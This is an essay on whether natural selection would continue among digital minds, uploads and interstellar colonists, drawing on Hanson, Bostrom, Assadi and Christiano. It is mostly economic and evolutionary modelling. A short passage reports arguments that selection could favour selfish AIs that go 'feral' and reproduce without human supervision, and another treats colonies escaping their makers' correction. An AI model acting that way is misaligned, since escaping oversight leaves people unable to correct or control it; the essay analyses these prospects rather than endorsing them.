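Millidge also regards distance as the last protection for a mind's sovereignty, its freedom from outsiders who could predict or rewrite it. His argument can be put like this:

1. Nothing can influence a distant mind faster than light can reach it.
2. So if a mind is far enough away, nobody at its place of origin can correct it before it has changed in ways of its own.
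3. Such a mind becomes sovereign, unless its makers copied their values into it so exactly that they already know how it will choose.

Distance makes outside interference impossible only where no signal can ever arrive. Because the universe is expanding, light that leaves the Earth now will never reach galaxies more than about 17 billion light years away. But gravity holds the Milky Way together, so distance within it only delays interference. If a colony at the nearest star rebelled, the news would take 4.2 years to reach the solar system, and a fleet at half the speed of light would take another 8.5 years to arrive. The colony might obey because it expected the fleet, even though nobody could rewrite its mind in the meantime. But colonists who thought a thousand times faster than humans would have the equivalent of almost 13,000 years to prepare.

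The exception for exact copies depends on whether anyone could keep values unchanged for billions of years, and on whether selection would favour colonists whose values had changed. Even perfect copies would behave differently once their histories differed, as Millidge acknowledges. The makers would know how the copies made decisions without knowing which decisions they faced.

Being predictable probably would not make such a copy less independent either. If someone knows a friend so well that she can foresee all his choices, he still makes them himself. The same would be true of a perfect copy in a galaxy that no signal can reach, and nobody could stop it from doing what it chose.

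## Whether natural selection would continue

A colony that nobody can reach may still change from within. Natural selection will act on its minds if they differ in some trait, pass that trait on to their descendants, and reproduce at different rates because of it.

### Whether digital minds would meet the conditions

Copying errors would be the easiest source of variation to remove. Bostrom points out in *The Future of Human Evolution* that engineers could check each copy of an emulation against the original before running it. They could also encrypt self-copying machines so that almost any random change would destroy the machine instead of producing a mutant. But minds would still diverge as they learned, gained new abilities or exchanged parts. An engineer who combined a colleague's ambition with her own patience might behave in ways nobody predicted. There would also be variation from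 the start, since some people alive today would surely make many copies of themselves if they could.

Natural selection requires inheritance, and digital minds would inherit more than animals do, because a copy starts with everything the original has learned. Even among humans, some traits that affect reproduction pass from parents to children without genes. Bostrom mentions the Hutterites, a Christian sect that opposes birth control. Research from 1953 found that Hutterite women had nine children each on average. Inheritance would fail only if minds built successors that didn't resemble them. For example, selection couldn't make patience more common if impatient minds were as likely as patient ones to build patient successors.

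Differences in reproduction take a long time to change a human population, because children grow up slowly. Emulations would have no childhood, and Bostrom suggests that their numbers could double within days. A government could allow each mind exactly one successor, or hold a lottery for permission to make copies. Either rule would stop traits from affecting reproduction, but only while everyone obeyed it.

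### Whether planned change counts as natural selection

Some people would object that this is no longer natural selection. Mutations in animals are random, but an engineer can plan an improvement, and a digital mind can pass on what it learned during its life. Engineers can also reach designs that gradual evolution can't. If a better design needs ten changes and each is harmful without the others, an engineer can make all ten at once, while mutants with one change will usually die out before the rest appear.

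These differences affect how fast a population changes and in what direction, but the conditions for selection can be met whatever the source of variation. In *Theories Of Unnatural Selection*, Hanson accepts that selection of the kind Earth has seen will basically end once competing firms design our descendants. He still expects fierce competition among the things these firms design and asks biologists to help develop a theory of it.

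Selection and deliberate design can work together, and their effects can be measured separately. Suppose a firm's engineers score 50 for patience on average. The firm copies the patient ones more often, which raises the average to 52, and then edits every new copy to add 10 points. Selection has contributed 2 points and design 10. If the firm had edited its existing engineers without copying or deleting any, the whole change would have come from design. But if firms that edit for patience grow faster and open more branches, selection will also act on how firms design their engineers.

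*The Selfish Machine* compares the evolution of AI with domestication. People choose which systems to copy, and they may choose docile and obedient ones, as breeders did with dogs. This meets the minimal definition of natural selection, but it is less typically Darwinian because intelligent planners set the criteria. The paper responds to the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, who argues that selection would favour selfish AIs. It describes this outcome as doubtful even in a ruthless market, but accepts that AIs could become very dangerous if they went "feral" and reproduced without human supervision. The comparison with domestication is reasonable as long as people can afford to keep their criteria, but a company that insists on docile systems may go bankrupt if its rivals earn more from less docile ones.

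### Small advantages, luck and limited resources

Over a long enough time, selection can turn a tiny advantage into an enormous one. If two lineages start with equal numbers and grow by 2.0 and 2.1 per cent a year, the faster one is only about 10 per cent larger after a century. After 10,000 years, the ratio between them is

(1.021 / 1.020)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 18,000.

This calculation leaves out drift, which is change in a population due to luck. In a standard model of a constant population of one million, a single new variant with no effect on reproduction has a one-in-a-million chance of eventually replacing all the others. A variant with an advantage of 0.1 per cent per generation has a chance of about 1 in 500. That is 2,000 times as high, but the variant will still probably die out while it is rare. In a population of ten, the chances are 10 per cent without the advantage and 10.1 per cent with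 it. If minds merged until only ten superminds remained, small advantages would therefore have almost no effect on which one lasted longest.

Neither lineage could grow at these rates for 10,000 years. At 2 per cent a year, one mind would have about 10⁸⁶ descendants by then, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Settling other stars would not help for long. As Bostrom notes, even colonists who spread in every direction at the speed of light would gain resources more slowly than an unchecked population grows. Between the thousandth and the two-thousandth year, the volume they had reached would increase eightfold, while a population growing at 2 per cent a year would increase about 400 million times.

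Once the population reaches its limit, the outcome depends on who can use the resources. Suppose there is room for a million minds, and each year enough minds die at random to bring the population back to that number. The faster lineage still comes to outnumber the slower one by 18,000 to 1, which leaves the slower lineage with about 55 minds. If each lineage instead owns half the computers and nobody can take them, both stop growing at 500,000 minds. Scarcity could also favor the slower lineage. Suppose the faster lineage can survive only while energy costs less than 10 a day, but the slower one can pay 11. As more minds compete for energy, its price rises above 10 and the faster lineage shrinks.

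However, secure property would not protect the slower lineage's share of the future. Bostrom distinguishes being driven to extinction from becoming an ever smaller fraction of the whole. The faster lineage could settle every unclaimed star while the slower one kept all its original computers.

Competition may seem less important today than it would be in such a future, but Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* gives two reasons why this could be temporary. First, people now have much more than they need, so they can survive despite practices that put them at a disadvantage. If wealth eventually stops growing and population doesn't, that surplus will disappear. Second, technology has changed too fast for any set of institutions to replace all the others. A lineage with an advantage of 0.1 percentage points a year needs about 9,400 years to go from 1 to 99 per cent of the population.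 If a new technology puts a different lineage ahead every century, none of them gets that far. But technology may one day stop improving, and one lineage could then keep its advantage long enough to replace the rest.

### Hanson's case that selection would persist

Hanson argues in *On Evolved Values* that most of the ways in which people might hope to escape selection would only redirect it. His reasoning has these steps:

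1. Rulers, laws and social norms are part of the environment in which minds reproduce.
2. If they determine who may reproduce, selection will favour minds that can please or influence them.
3. If whole teams or communities reproduce together, selection will act on those larger units.
4. Selection will therefore continue unless someone stops, or slows to a crawl, the changes that let some types outreproduce others.
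5. Only a strong government over the whole civilisation could do this, and only until the civilisation met another one.

If large mobs punished anyone who broke their norms, for example, selection would favour minds that were good at pleasing mobs. Hanson also warns against mistaking influence for success. People whose work promotes the colour purple might make it more common for a while, but if they leave fewer successors than their rivals, purple will decline once too few of them remain to promote it.

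The second step holds only if a ruler's decisions depend on traits that minds pass on, and decisions made by a fair lottery would not. A ruler could also use selection deliberately. Suppose minds that never stop working earn 12 a day, minds that make time for music earn 10, and both spend all their earnings on copies. If the two groups are equally numerous, taxing each non-stop worker 2 a day and giving the money to the musicians would leave the workers with 10 and the musicians with 12. Selection would continue, but in a direction the ruler had chosen. Bostrom recommends taxes and subsidies of this kind. Hanson accepts, in an addition to his post, that the traits that lead to the most descendants might also be ones that people value, but he thinks it would be hard to maintain that overlap for long.

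Hanson would not stop evolution even if he could, because he thinks a civilisation that stays still in a changing universe risks slow decline. That seems a serious danger if the government prevents all change. But a government could control who reproduces and still let minds invent things. Bostrom describes one that permits experiments and intervenes only if they begin to threaten its constitution. Hanson could answer that a government without rivals may not notice its own decline, since it has nobody more successful to compare itself with.

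### Colonists at an expanding frontier

Interstellar travel would make it harder for any government to control reproduction. In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson tries to work out how colonists would live a million years from now near the edge of a region expanding from Earth. He assumes that technology has stopped improving and is much the same everywhere. Useful resources lie in "oases", such as stars, with almost nothing in between. Colonists send out seeds as small as a grain of pollen or as large as a battleship. A seed that reaches an unoccupied oasis builds up industry there and launches more seeds. Hanson estimates at least a 5 per cent chance that these assumptions will apply well to at least 5 per cent of our descendants.

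Small differences in speed would add up over such distances. If stars are ten light years apart and seeds travel at half the speed of light, colonists who stay 100 years at each star need 120 years for every ten light years, while those who stay 99 years need 119. After a million years, the faster colonists are about 700 light years, or 70 stars, ahead. Slower colonists on the same route would find that others had already taken the best resources.

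Hanson concludes that life at the front would be as hard as it is for most wild animals. Colonists would put almost nothing into luxuries and ignore what happened to an oasis after their seeds had left. They would also accept that most seeds fail. Like a plant, an oasis might launch thousands of seeds, and on average one would found a colony that launched thousands more. Colonists would be more careful about risks that could destroy many seeds at once, because such losses don't average out.

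Selection could have little effect for a very long time on many worlds far behind the colonisation front. Colonists who fell a little behind would take greater risks to catch up, but a few might settle permanently. Hanson assumes that defending a developed oasis takes far fewer resources than conquering it, so the first settlers could keep out invaders indefinitely. Selection for speed would only weakly discourage colonists from leaving settlers behind, and the settlers' traits might depend on accidents in how their behaviour was encoded.

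Hanson points out that the race begins only if colonists with different strategies escape. While the region around Earth is still growing or innovating quickly, it can send richer and more advanced forces after anyone who breaks its rules. Once growth slows, it can no longer catch them. If a government had made all colonists alike by then, and had them watch one another for changes, it could keep expansion as slow as it liked. But one or two determined racers might be enough to start the competition, given enough generations.

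Bostrom suggests that a government could wait to colonise until it can build colonists with a basic desire to obey its laws and to pass on that desire. As technology improved, it would check new colonies more strictly. Suppose generation n founds n² colonies, since a sphere's surface grows with the square of its radius. If each colony has a one-in-a-million chance of breaking the law, the expected number of rebel colonies in total reaches one by generation 144. If the chance instead starts at one in two million and halves with each generation, the expected total never exceeds six in a million, however long expansion continues. The plan therefore depends on checks that keep improving, but Hanson assumes that technology eventually stops improving.

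### Governments, treaties and defences

Assadi asks when humanity could choose its own future, as opposed to an "evolutionary future" in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. Farming is his main historical example. It produced more food from the same land than hunting and gathering, so farming societies grew larger and tended to win wars over territory. Nearly everyone eventually became a farmer, although early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than the people they replaced.

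Assadi considers three things that could prevent an evolutionary future, beginning with a world government. This would be a form of singleton, and Bostrom argues that only a singleton could control evolution. If one country taxes its most productive minds to support musicians, a country without the tax will grow faster, and selection will act between countries instead of between minds. The first country might even drop its tax before losing anything, because it expects to lose. A singleton can keep the tax because it has no rivals.

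A singleton might come from treaties between superorganisms, as Shulman proposed, or from conquest. Assadi notes that the industrial revolution took Britain from about 1 to 15 per cent of the world economy, and suggests that a similar acceleration might take a country from 15 to 95 per cent. The 95 per cent seems a little high, because if the country's output grew as much relative to everyone else's as Britain's did, its share would reach about 75 per cent. Rivals with nuclear weapons might still be able to resist it. A temporary world government would not be enough to end natural selection, since even one that lasted a million years would cover only a small part of the time for which the Earth can support life.

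Separate powers might instead agree to restrain competition. Assadi describes how fishers in Alanya, Turkey, limited licences in the 1970s and divided the sea into numbered spots. They drew lots for starting spots, and each moved one spot along every day. They enforced the rules themselves, without a government. Such agreements are harder between powers that can hide what they are doing. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that rivals could jointly build robots to enforce a treaty, but each would have to trust the other's work. Entrants in a 2015 programming contest had to write software for nuclear inspections that looked honest to expert readers but secretly helped one side cheat. The winning program could accept an object with very little fissile material as a warhead. Advanced AIs might find it easier to prove their intentions, though Assadi points out that a large neural network may be as hard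 to read as a brain.

A strong advantage for defence could make agreement unnecessary. Hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands kept their way of life partly because farmers once had no ships that could reach them. Hanson's settled oases would be safe for a similar reason. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will separate groups of galaxies completely, but nobody knows whether technology will favour defence before then.

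Assadi combines these possibilities into a minimum probability, assuming that humanity survives and that nothing else could prevent an evolutionary future:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defence, given neither).

If the three terms are 50, 60 and 70 per cent, multiplying them gives a minimum of 21 per cent. It is a minimum because a safeguard could exist without anyone using it. For the minimum to fall below 1 per cent, three equally likely safeguards would each need about a 79 per cent chance of existing if the earlier ones didn't. The formula doesn't give the probability that selection will continue, because selection could also continue under a government that steered it and so had chosen its future.

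### Error correction and lock-in

Selection would also stop if minds stayed so alike that there were no differences for it to act on. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that advanced AI could keep a civilisation's institutions stable until a worldwide catastrophe or intelligent opponents disrupted them. This would be a form of lock-in, in which values or institutions stay fixed for a very long time. AI could store complicated values digitally, correct copying errors, and keep copies far enough apart to survive local disasters. Assadi adds that human values change partly because people die and their successors disagree with them, whereas AI systems need not die and their owners could reset any that changed.

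A majority vote between three copies shows how error correction works. If each copy of a bit has an independent chance p of being wrong, the vote fails when two or three copies are wrong. The probability of this is

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³ ≈ 3p².

Suppose a file contains a trillion bits and each has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping in a year. A single copy gains about a million errors a year. If a program compares three copies every year and repairs them by majority vote, about three errors a year get through. With five copies, about one error gets through every 100,000 years, and with seven, about one every 29 billion years, roughly twice the present age of the universe. But the vote doesn't protect against someone who edits all seven copies or against a mistake in the original.

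The vote also doesn't fix what a mind will do after someone starts it from the file. The founders of a civilisation might store a mind whose basic rule is to obey the majority of adults. Ten thousand years later, some citizens might be able to make a million copies of themselves overnight, and others might have partly merged. Every bit of the rule would be intact, but the mind would have to decide who counts as an adult. Two minds started from the same file may decide differently because they have learned different things. If one answer leads people to make more copies of the mind that gave it, and those copies keep what it has learned, selection can act without any change to the founders' file.

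This would be less of a problem if an owner could protect a mind's goals and leave the rest of it free to learn. But Hanson's doubt that values can be so easily separated from the rest of a mind applies here too, and even goals stated in plain words need interpretation. Bostrom suggests that a mind could appoint a copy of itself to oversee a change and reverse it if the result seemed worse. The copy would share the old values, but it might not understand what the changed mind had learned, so it could reject an improvement or miss a danger.

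The writer Brian Tomasik also doubts that goals would stay stable through major self-modifications. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* gives an example from Caspar Oesterheld. A singleton that expected competition from extraterrestrials might have to build more powerful successors before it could check that they shared all its goals, so its values could change even before it met any competitors.

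### Competition inside a single mind

If one mind controlled everything, selection could not favour it over other minds, but it could still act on its parts. Tomasik (2013) notes in *The Future of Darwinism* that competition often continues inside larger units. Firms and politicians compete within a state, and neurons may compete to establish connections within a brain. Ideas and songs compete for people's attention, and those that suit human tastes spread whether or not they help anyone have children.

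Tomasik describes some thinking as a competition held in advance, in which a person imagines several actions and chooses the one with the best predicted result. Other problems need no competition. For example, one can find the value of x that maximizes 2 + x − x² by setting the derivative, 1 − 2x, to zero, which gives x = ½, instead of trying many values and keeping the best. A very intelligent mind might solve more of its problems directly and have less use for competing ideas.

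A supermind that copied its most successful subminds, along with their skills and habits, would meet all three conditions for natural selection. A submind could then spread by doing good work or by making its work look successful. Comparing ideas is not enough for selection in the biological sense, because the chosen idea need not reproduce. For example, when a chess player considers ten moves and chooses one, that move does not produce a new generation of moves.

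When a population has only one group, selection between groups cannot offset selection within it. In the example used for Price's equation, helpers made up 80 per cent of one group. If that group is alone and the same rules apply in every generation, their share falls to about 9 per cent in ten generations. A supermind without rivals would be in this position if some of its subminds could gain copies at the expense of the whole.

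A lone supermind could respond to harmful lineages of subminds by inspecting its subminds or restoring them from a saved original. But unlike an animal, it would have no offspring to start afresh in, so it would have to find and remove every harmful lineage while it kept running.

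## What evolved creatures would want

Natural selection can favour creatures that don't want descendants. Bostrom points out in *The Future of Human Evolution* that a man who wanted as many offspring as possible would probably do best to keep donating sperm, but few men have that wish. People instead have proxy preferences, which are desires for things that usually led to descendants, such as food, sex, friends and respect.

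In *On Evolved Values*, Hanson predicts that this will change. With enough further evolution, he thinks, our descendants will know directly and abstractly that they value having more descendants, and will treat everything else as a means to that end. His argument has five premises:

1. Selection will go on acting on creatures with minds.
2. It will favour values according to their effects on reproduction.
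3. These creatures will live in varied and changing environments.
4. In such environments, an abstract goal of having descendants guides action better than a collection of proxy preferences.
5. Evolution can produce minds that hold the goal in this form.

The first premise fails if someone gains lasting control over who reproduces. The second is almost true by definition, but it only describes behavior. Hanson says that evolved creatures will behave as if they had accurate beliefs and wanted many descendants, at least in the environments where they evolved. A creature that wants things that reliably lead to descendants fits that description even if it has never thought about descendants. The claim that our descendants will know what they value therefore depends on the last three premises.

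### Proxies against a direct goal

Suppose that minds with proxy preferences make the best choice for their lineage in 95 per cent of familiar situations but only 50 per cent of new ones. Minds that reason directly about descendants get 90 per cent right in both, because reasoning sometimes goes wrong. If s is the share of situations that are new, direct reasoning wins when

0.95(1 − s) + 0.5s < 0.90,

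which is true once s is more than about 11 per cent. If a fifth of situations are new, the proxies choose well 86 per cent of the time. Should each lineage grow in proportion to its success, a hundred generations would make the direct reasoners about 94 times as common relative to the others as they were at the start.

Contraception shows how a proxy can fail. A desire for sex reliably led to children until people could have sex without conceiving. Bostrom thinks that if technology and society froze as they are now, humans might well evolve a direct preference for reproductive success. But they might instead evolve a strong aversion to birth control, or a culture of large families might spread before either trait evolved. An aversion to birth control is also a proxy, and it would work only until someone invented a way of avoiding children that it didn't cover.

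Hanson's prediction therefore depends on creatures continuing to meet new situations, but the interstellar colonists he describes, whose technology no longer improves, may not do so. After a million years of settling one star after another, a colonist might rarely meet anything its ancestors had not met many times, so inherited tastes could serve it very well.

A mind could also use both methods, relying on proxies in familiar situations and reasoning directly in new ones. If a fifth of situations were new, it would choose well 94 per cent of the time. It would still beat a pure direct reasoner as long as it recognised more than half of the new situations as new. So selection would probably leave many tastes and habits in place. Hanson could accept this, because his prediction concerns what happens when a mind notices a conflict. For example, an engineer would have the values he describes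 if she enjoyed building bridges but gave it up as soon as it stopped helping her lineage.

The engineer herself may not have to hold the abstract goal. If her firm wants to open as many branches as possible, it can edit its workers every month so that they love whatever it currently needs. Their proxies would never go out of date, and only the owner would have to think about growth. Hanson expects larger units to value the reproduction of both the whole and its parts. But sterile insects show that a part can serve its unit without wanting to reproduce, and presumably without understanding what the unit is for.

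Wanting descendants is also different from being good at producing them. Suppose one lineage wants only descendants but leaves two successors per mind, while a more skilful lineage cares only moderately about descendants and leaves three. As the skilful lineage spreads, the average desire for descendants falls. Values could therefore move away from Hanson's end point for a long time before moving towards it. His prediction about the very long run could still be right, since a mind with both the skill and the desire might eventually appear and leave more successors than either lineage.

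### Why natural selection has relied on proxies

Several economists have tried to explain why animals don't already have a single goal if it is so useful. Their explanations also indicate when proxies would stop being useful.

One explanation is that no animal has enough offspring to learn from. In *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, Robson (2001) argues that a creature that judged its choices by the offspring that followed would often mistake luck for success. *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior* (Robson and Robalino 2025) gives an example with two options. Option A leads to two offspring with probability two thirds and otherwise to one. Option B leads to two with probability one third and otherwise to one. A creature tries each once and then keeps to whichever did better, tossing a coin if they did equally well. It settles on the worse option a third of the time, so it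 averages about 1.56 offspring. A creature born with a taste for A averages 1.67, because the taste reflects the results of many ancestors' choices.

Digital minds could get round this problem by pooling their results. If a hundred copies tried each option, the chance of settling on the worse one would be less than one in a million. But if a choice affects only how many descendants a lineage has in a thousand years, they would have to wait that long for the results, however many copies tried it.

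The second explanation is ignorance. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, prove that a creature that understood the world perfectly would do best by caring only about descendants. In their model, a creature decides whether to accept something, such as a meal. Let Δ be how much accepting really adds to its chance of surviving to reproduce, and let δ be its own estimate of this. Survival is worth 1 to the creature, and the pleasure of eating is worth y, so it eats when δ + y is above zero. Selection favours the y for which

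E(Δ | δ = −y) = 0.

In words, when the pleasure is just enough to make the creature eat, eating and refusing should on average be equally good for it. The best value of y is zero only if the creature judges correctly, on average, in the cases where the two options look equal. Errors in other cases don't matter, because a small change in pleasure wouldn't affect what the creature does.

In one example, a creature knows its exact chance of surviving if it eats, which is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. If it refuses, its chance is always one third, but it doesn't know this and guesses at random between 0 and 1. When the two chances look equal to the creature, eating is actually better by a sixth on average. The best amount of pleasure in eating, y, is one third. The creature survives 50 per cent of the time without any pleasure in eating and 52.5 per cent with the best amount.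 If it knew that refusing gave it a one-third chance, it would survive 55.6 per cent of the time and would have no need to enjoy its food. The pleasure therefore makes up for less than half of what the creature loses through ignorance.

Small mutations can easily make an animal slightly fonder of carrots, but it is far harder for them to build a brain that contains the facts about vitamin A. Samuelson and Swinkels therefore treat the lack of such knowledge as the main constraint on evolution. *Biology and the Arguments of Utility* (Rayo and Robson, 2012) arrives at a similar condition. The best utility function would be the number of offspring if individuals knew both what they saw around them and everything their lineage's history could have taught them. Nobody is born knowing that a partner's immune system affects their children's health, but partners with compatible immune systems seem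 to smell better, which makes up for some of that ignorance.

Samuelson and Swinkels explain temptation in the same way. An animal can often judge reliably that a hunt is too dangerous, because it can observe the herds and the weather. Its judgement that it can safely skip a meal is less reliable, because a famine may come after many years of plenty. So it may help if the animal finds it painful to refuse food in front of it, but not food it would have to hunt. The resulting inner conflict is useful because it gives the animal's judgement more weight where that judgement is better. A digital mind could have a record of how reliable each kind of judgement had been, so it would not need to suffer.

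The remaining explanation is complexity, which knowledge doesn't remove. Robson compares utility to the scores used by the chess program Deep Blue. It couldn't follow every line of play to the end of the game, so it looked a limited number of moves ahead and scored the position by things like the pieces left. A mind that knew all the laws of nature would have the same trouble predicting how many descendants it would have in a million years. But a chess program treats its queen only as a proxy for winning and will give it up to force checkmate, so complexity explains why minds would keep using proxies, but not why they would want them for their own sake.

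These explanations all rest on models of how preferences could have evolved. Vromen (2003), in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, objects that Robson's scenarios ignore useful distinctions made by other evolutionary theorists. But if the models are roughly right, Hanson's fourth premise is much more plausible for digital minds than for animals, because digital minds could pool experience and begin life with a library of facts.

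The fifth premise also becomes easier to accept. In an animal, a faint wish for descendants would do little good without the understanding to act on it, so selection might never start to favor the wish, but an engineer could supply both together.

### How patient they would be

Hanson says little in his post about when descendants should arrive or how much risk to take for them, but he had discussed both in *Evolved Preferences* (Hanson, 1997). There he summarised a 1990 model by the economists Ingemar Hansson and Charles Stuart. With sexual reproduction, a child carries half of each parent's genes, so selection in a stable population should favour people who value a benefit half as much for each generation they have to wait. If a generation lasts 25 years, that is a discount of about 2.8 per cent a year, which Hanson thought fitted historical interest rates. In the tribal societies that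 Hansson and Stuart considered, the rate varied with age and sex. Young men discounted the future heavily, while children and men over 35 were more patient.

Reproducing by exact copying removes the reason to halve the value of a benefit with each generation of delay. A creature that does halve it values a benefit ten generations away at 1/1,024 of an immediate one, while a creature whose successors are exact copies values both equally. Hanson also cites a 1992 paper by Lawrence Blume and David Easley, in which asexual reproduction selects for investors who discount the future as little as possible and have the most accurate beliefs. He concluded that the future might belong to very patient, risk-averse minds that reproduce without sex, rather than to the impatient young adventurers of science fiction.

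A patient mind may still be in a great hurry. Robson and Robalino show that a creature should give up one offspring this year only if it gets at least

λ/S

offspring next year in return, where λ is the factor by which its lineage grows each year and S is its chance of surviving until then. Offspring that arrive early are worth more in a growing population because they start to multiply sooner. If the lineage grows by 2 per cent a year and the creature has a 99 per cent chance of survival, one offspring now is worth about 1.03 next year. For emulations whose numbers double every two weeks, one copy now would be worth 67 million a year later.

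Such growth can't last. Robson and Robalino point out that over the 1.8 million years of human evolution, average growth must have been very close to zero. Once growth has stopped, the discount depends only on the risk of death. A mind that kept backups and had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being lost each year would discount the future by about 0.1 per cent a year. Selection could produce minds that copy themselves as fast as they can while there is spare hardware and then plan thousands of years ahead.

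### How much risk they would take

Suppose that a mind can take a gamble that has an equal chance of tripling its number of copies or cutting it to a fifth. The average result is (3 + 0.2)/2 = 1.6. If every member of a large lineage takes the gamble separately, good and bad luck nearly cancel out, and the lineage grows by 60 per cent a round. But if one event decides the outcome for everybody, the lineage as a whole triples in some rounds and falls to a fifth in others. One round of each multiplies it by 3 × 0.2 = 0.6, so over many rounds its typical growth factor is

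√(3 × 0.2) ≈ 0.77.

It shrinks by about 23 per cent a round. After ten rounds with five good results and five bad ones, about 8 per cent of it is left. The average over all possible histories is still 110 times the original number, but more than half of that comes from the one history in 1,024 in which every round goes well.

*A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility* (Robson, 1996) shows that selection favours creatures that are less averse to risks they face separately than to risks they share. It can even favour choosing a gamble that looks worse. Suppose a separate gamble multiplies a creature's copies by 2.9 or by 0.19, while a shared one multiplies them by 3 or by 0.2. The shared gamble is better for any individual, with good luck or bad. Yet a lineage that always chooses the shared gamble shrinks, while one that always chooses the separate gamble grows by about 54 per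 cent a round.

Robson and Robalino describe later work that qualifies this result. The contrast disappears in a model where creatures can reproduce at any moment and their birth and death rates don't depend on age, but it generally returns when those rates vary with age. In experiments, people also treated shared and separate risks differently, even when only the others in the laboratory shared their outcome.

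A lineage often does best when only some of its members gamble. If some take the shared gamble each round and the rest keep their numbers steady, the lineage grows fastest when 37.5 per cent gamble. Each round then multiplies its size by either 1.75 or 0.7, which gives typical growth of about 11 per cent a round. Exact copies would struggle to do this by reasoning alone, because if one decided to gamble, all the others would too. They would need a random draw to choose which of them gambled.

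Hanson mentions in *On Evolved Values* that the timing of descendants and the risks they share could matter, but he treats these as details. They change the content of the prediction without undermining it. A mind that tried to maximize its expected number of descendants would take the shared gamble every time, and its lineage would almost certainly die out.

### What counts as a descendant

An animal's offspring are separate creatures with known parents, so counting them is easy. Suppose that a thousand digital minds merge into one. If each counts the merged mind as one full descendant, then merging is as good for each of them as making one copy of itself, although it leaves one mind rather than a thousand. If each counts only its own share, merging leaves each with a thousandth of a descendant.

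Editing makes counting just as hard. One mind might leave 100 exact copies, and another 1,000 successors that each keep a twentieth of its traits. The second has done ten times as well if we count successors, but half as well if we measure how much of the original mind survives.

Even in biology, selection can favour helping relatives reproduce over having descendants, as sterile termite workers show. Biologists call the relevant measure inclusive fitness. It counts an individual's own reproduction plus its effects on its relatives' reproduction, weighted by relatedness. Engineers who insisted on having their own descendants would lose to a team whose members gave up successors to help their fellow copies make more.

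Hanson partly allows for this in *Coming Commitment Conflicts*, a follow-up to his prediction. He expects evolved minds to form packages, in which each part promotes the reproduction of the others, and to think carefully about which partners to commit to and for how long. Because partners might give biased advice about what would help the whole package, he suggests that they agree on a numerical measure of the package's reproduction and let people bet on which decision would raise that measure most.

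This would make the goal precise for one coalition, but it wouldn't determine which measure the coalition should choose. A coalition that counted heavily edited successors might grow faster than one that counted only exact copies. But after enough editing, its successors might no longer use that measure or have any of the traits it was meant to preserve. Since a goal lasts only as long as successors inherit it, it would probably be more accurate to predict that evolved minds will want the future to contain many minds, or many resources, devoted to the same goals as theirs. Counting minds could give a different answer from counting resources, since a billion small minds that cared only about copying themselves might live on a tiny fraction of what one large mind owned.

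There may also be more than one stable outcome, as Hanson grants. Suppose nobody will trade with a mind that doesn't make music. Minds that love music and minds that only want descendants will then both play. Neither kind will have an advantage, except that the music lovers might do slightly better because they don't have to work out that playing is worthwhile. If the custom ended, the minds that only want descendants would stop playing at once and gain an advantage. So which values survive would depend on how long such customs last.

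### If patient minds gather resources first

Once the prediction concerns goals in general, descendants lose their special place. The AI researcher Paul Christiano (2013), in *Why might the future be good?*, argues that selection doesn't favour self-interest at all. His argument can be set out like this:

1. A mind that cares about the far future has reason to survive, gather resources and protect them, whatever it finally wants to do with them.
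2. If minds can plan well and create successors with the same values, minds with different final goals will therefore compete about equally well.
3. Minds that care more about the far future will save more, and so gain influence over it.
4. What people want for the far future is much less selfish than what they want for themselves in the near term.
5. So the future will probably be more altruistic than the present.

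Someone who wants a universe full of happy people won't start making people happy while a rival fills the universe with copies of himself. She will expand as fast as the rival does, or join with others to stop him, and pursue her own aims later. Christiano thinks this hasn't happened before for two reasons. Animals don't plan far ahead, so they had to evolve short-range desires that led them to multiply. And people can't make successors who share their values, since children grow up with values of their own. Digital minds might be able to plan far ahead and make successors who share their values.

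His third premise works like compound interest. Suppose two investors earn 4 per cent a year, and one saves all of it while the other spends half. After 500 years, the patient investor has about 16,000 times as much. By the same arithmetic, altruists who spend half their income on helping people now fall behind a rival who spends nothing. A mind that wants only to multiply has an advantage because it is already getting what it wants while it expands.

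Altruists can win only if they can postpone their aims while they compete for resources, and eventually act on them. If minds divide up the reachable resources and can then defend what they hold, the altruists can use their share for those aims. But if the race never ends, they must keep postponing forever or lose. Waiting also gives their values a long time to change, and a lineage that has only expanded for a million years may no longer remember, or care, what the expansion was for.

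The fourth premise may be the weakest. Patient people can have terrible goals, and someone who wants to punish unbelievers forever has as much reason to save as someone who wants to cure them of disease. Christiano admits that his evidence about people's long-term values comes mostly from academics and intellectuals, and that people may try to sound admirable when they talk about the distant future. *Should we expect the future to be good*, a paper that examines his argument, says that even without fanatics we should doubt that people with our values will have disproportionate influence, and that they might not make the future go well even if they did.

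But Christiano needs only his first two premises to argue against Hanson. If they are true, a direct desire for descendants is one of many goals that could survive natural selection. Hanson can reply that a mind with any other final goal will sometimes be tempted to pursue it too early, and that even rare lapses add up over enough generations. Who is right depends mainly on how perfectly minds can plan and pass on their values.

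### If nobody is left to benefit

Bostrom's two scenarios are darker, because in them it hardly matters what anyone wants. In the first, which *The Future of Human Evolution* calls "The Mindless Outsourcers", engineers learn to separate the abilities of an uploaded mind into modules and to connect modules from different minds. An uploaded engineer stops doing her own arithmetic because she can rent a better module. Then she rents a language module, and finally one that reads her goals and makes her personal decisions for her. For uploads who prefer to do these things themselves, doing so is a hobby, and where earnings only just cover rent, even a cheap hobby will eventually bankrupt them. The result may be a rich and intricate economy with no conscious beings in it.

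Bostrom accepts that the modules might work less well apart, because an arithmetic module may have to fit a particular language module, and both may have to fit whatever makes the decisions. The most efficient package might then be about the size of a human mind. He thinks nobody can be confident of this, because human minds may be the best design only for human brains. Whether consciousness survives also depends on what it does. If flexible thought requires it, selection will preserve it wherever flexible thought is useful. If it is a side effect that uses no extra resources, selection won't remove it, but it could still be lost when engineers redesign the system for other reasons.

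The outsourcers would also be a problem for Hanson's prediction that creatures will know, directly and abstractly, that they want descendants. A network of modules could multiply very successfully without containing anything that knew or wanted anything. It might still behave as if it wanted descendants, just as an animal does.

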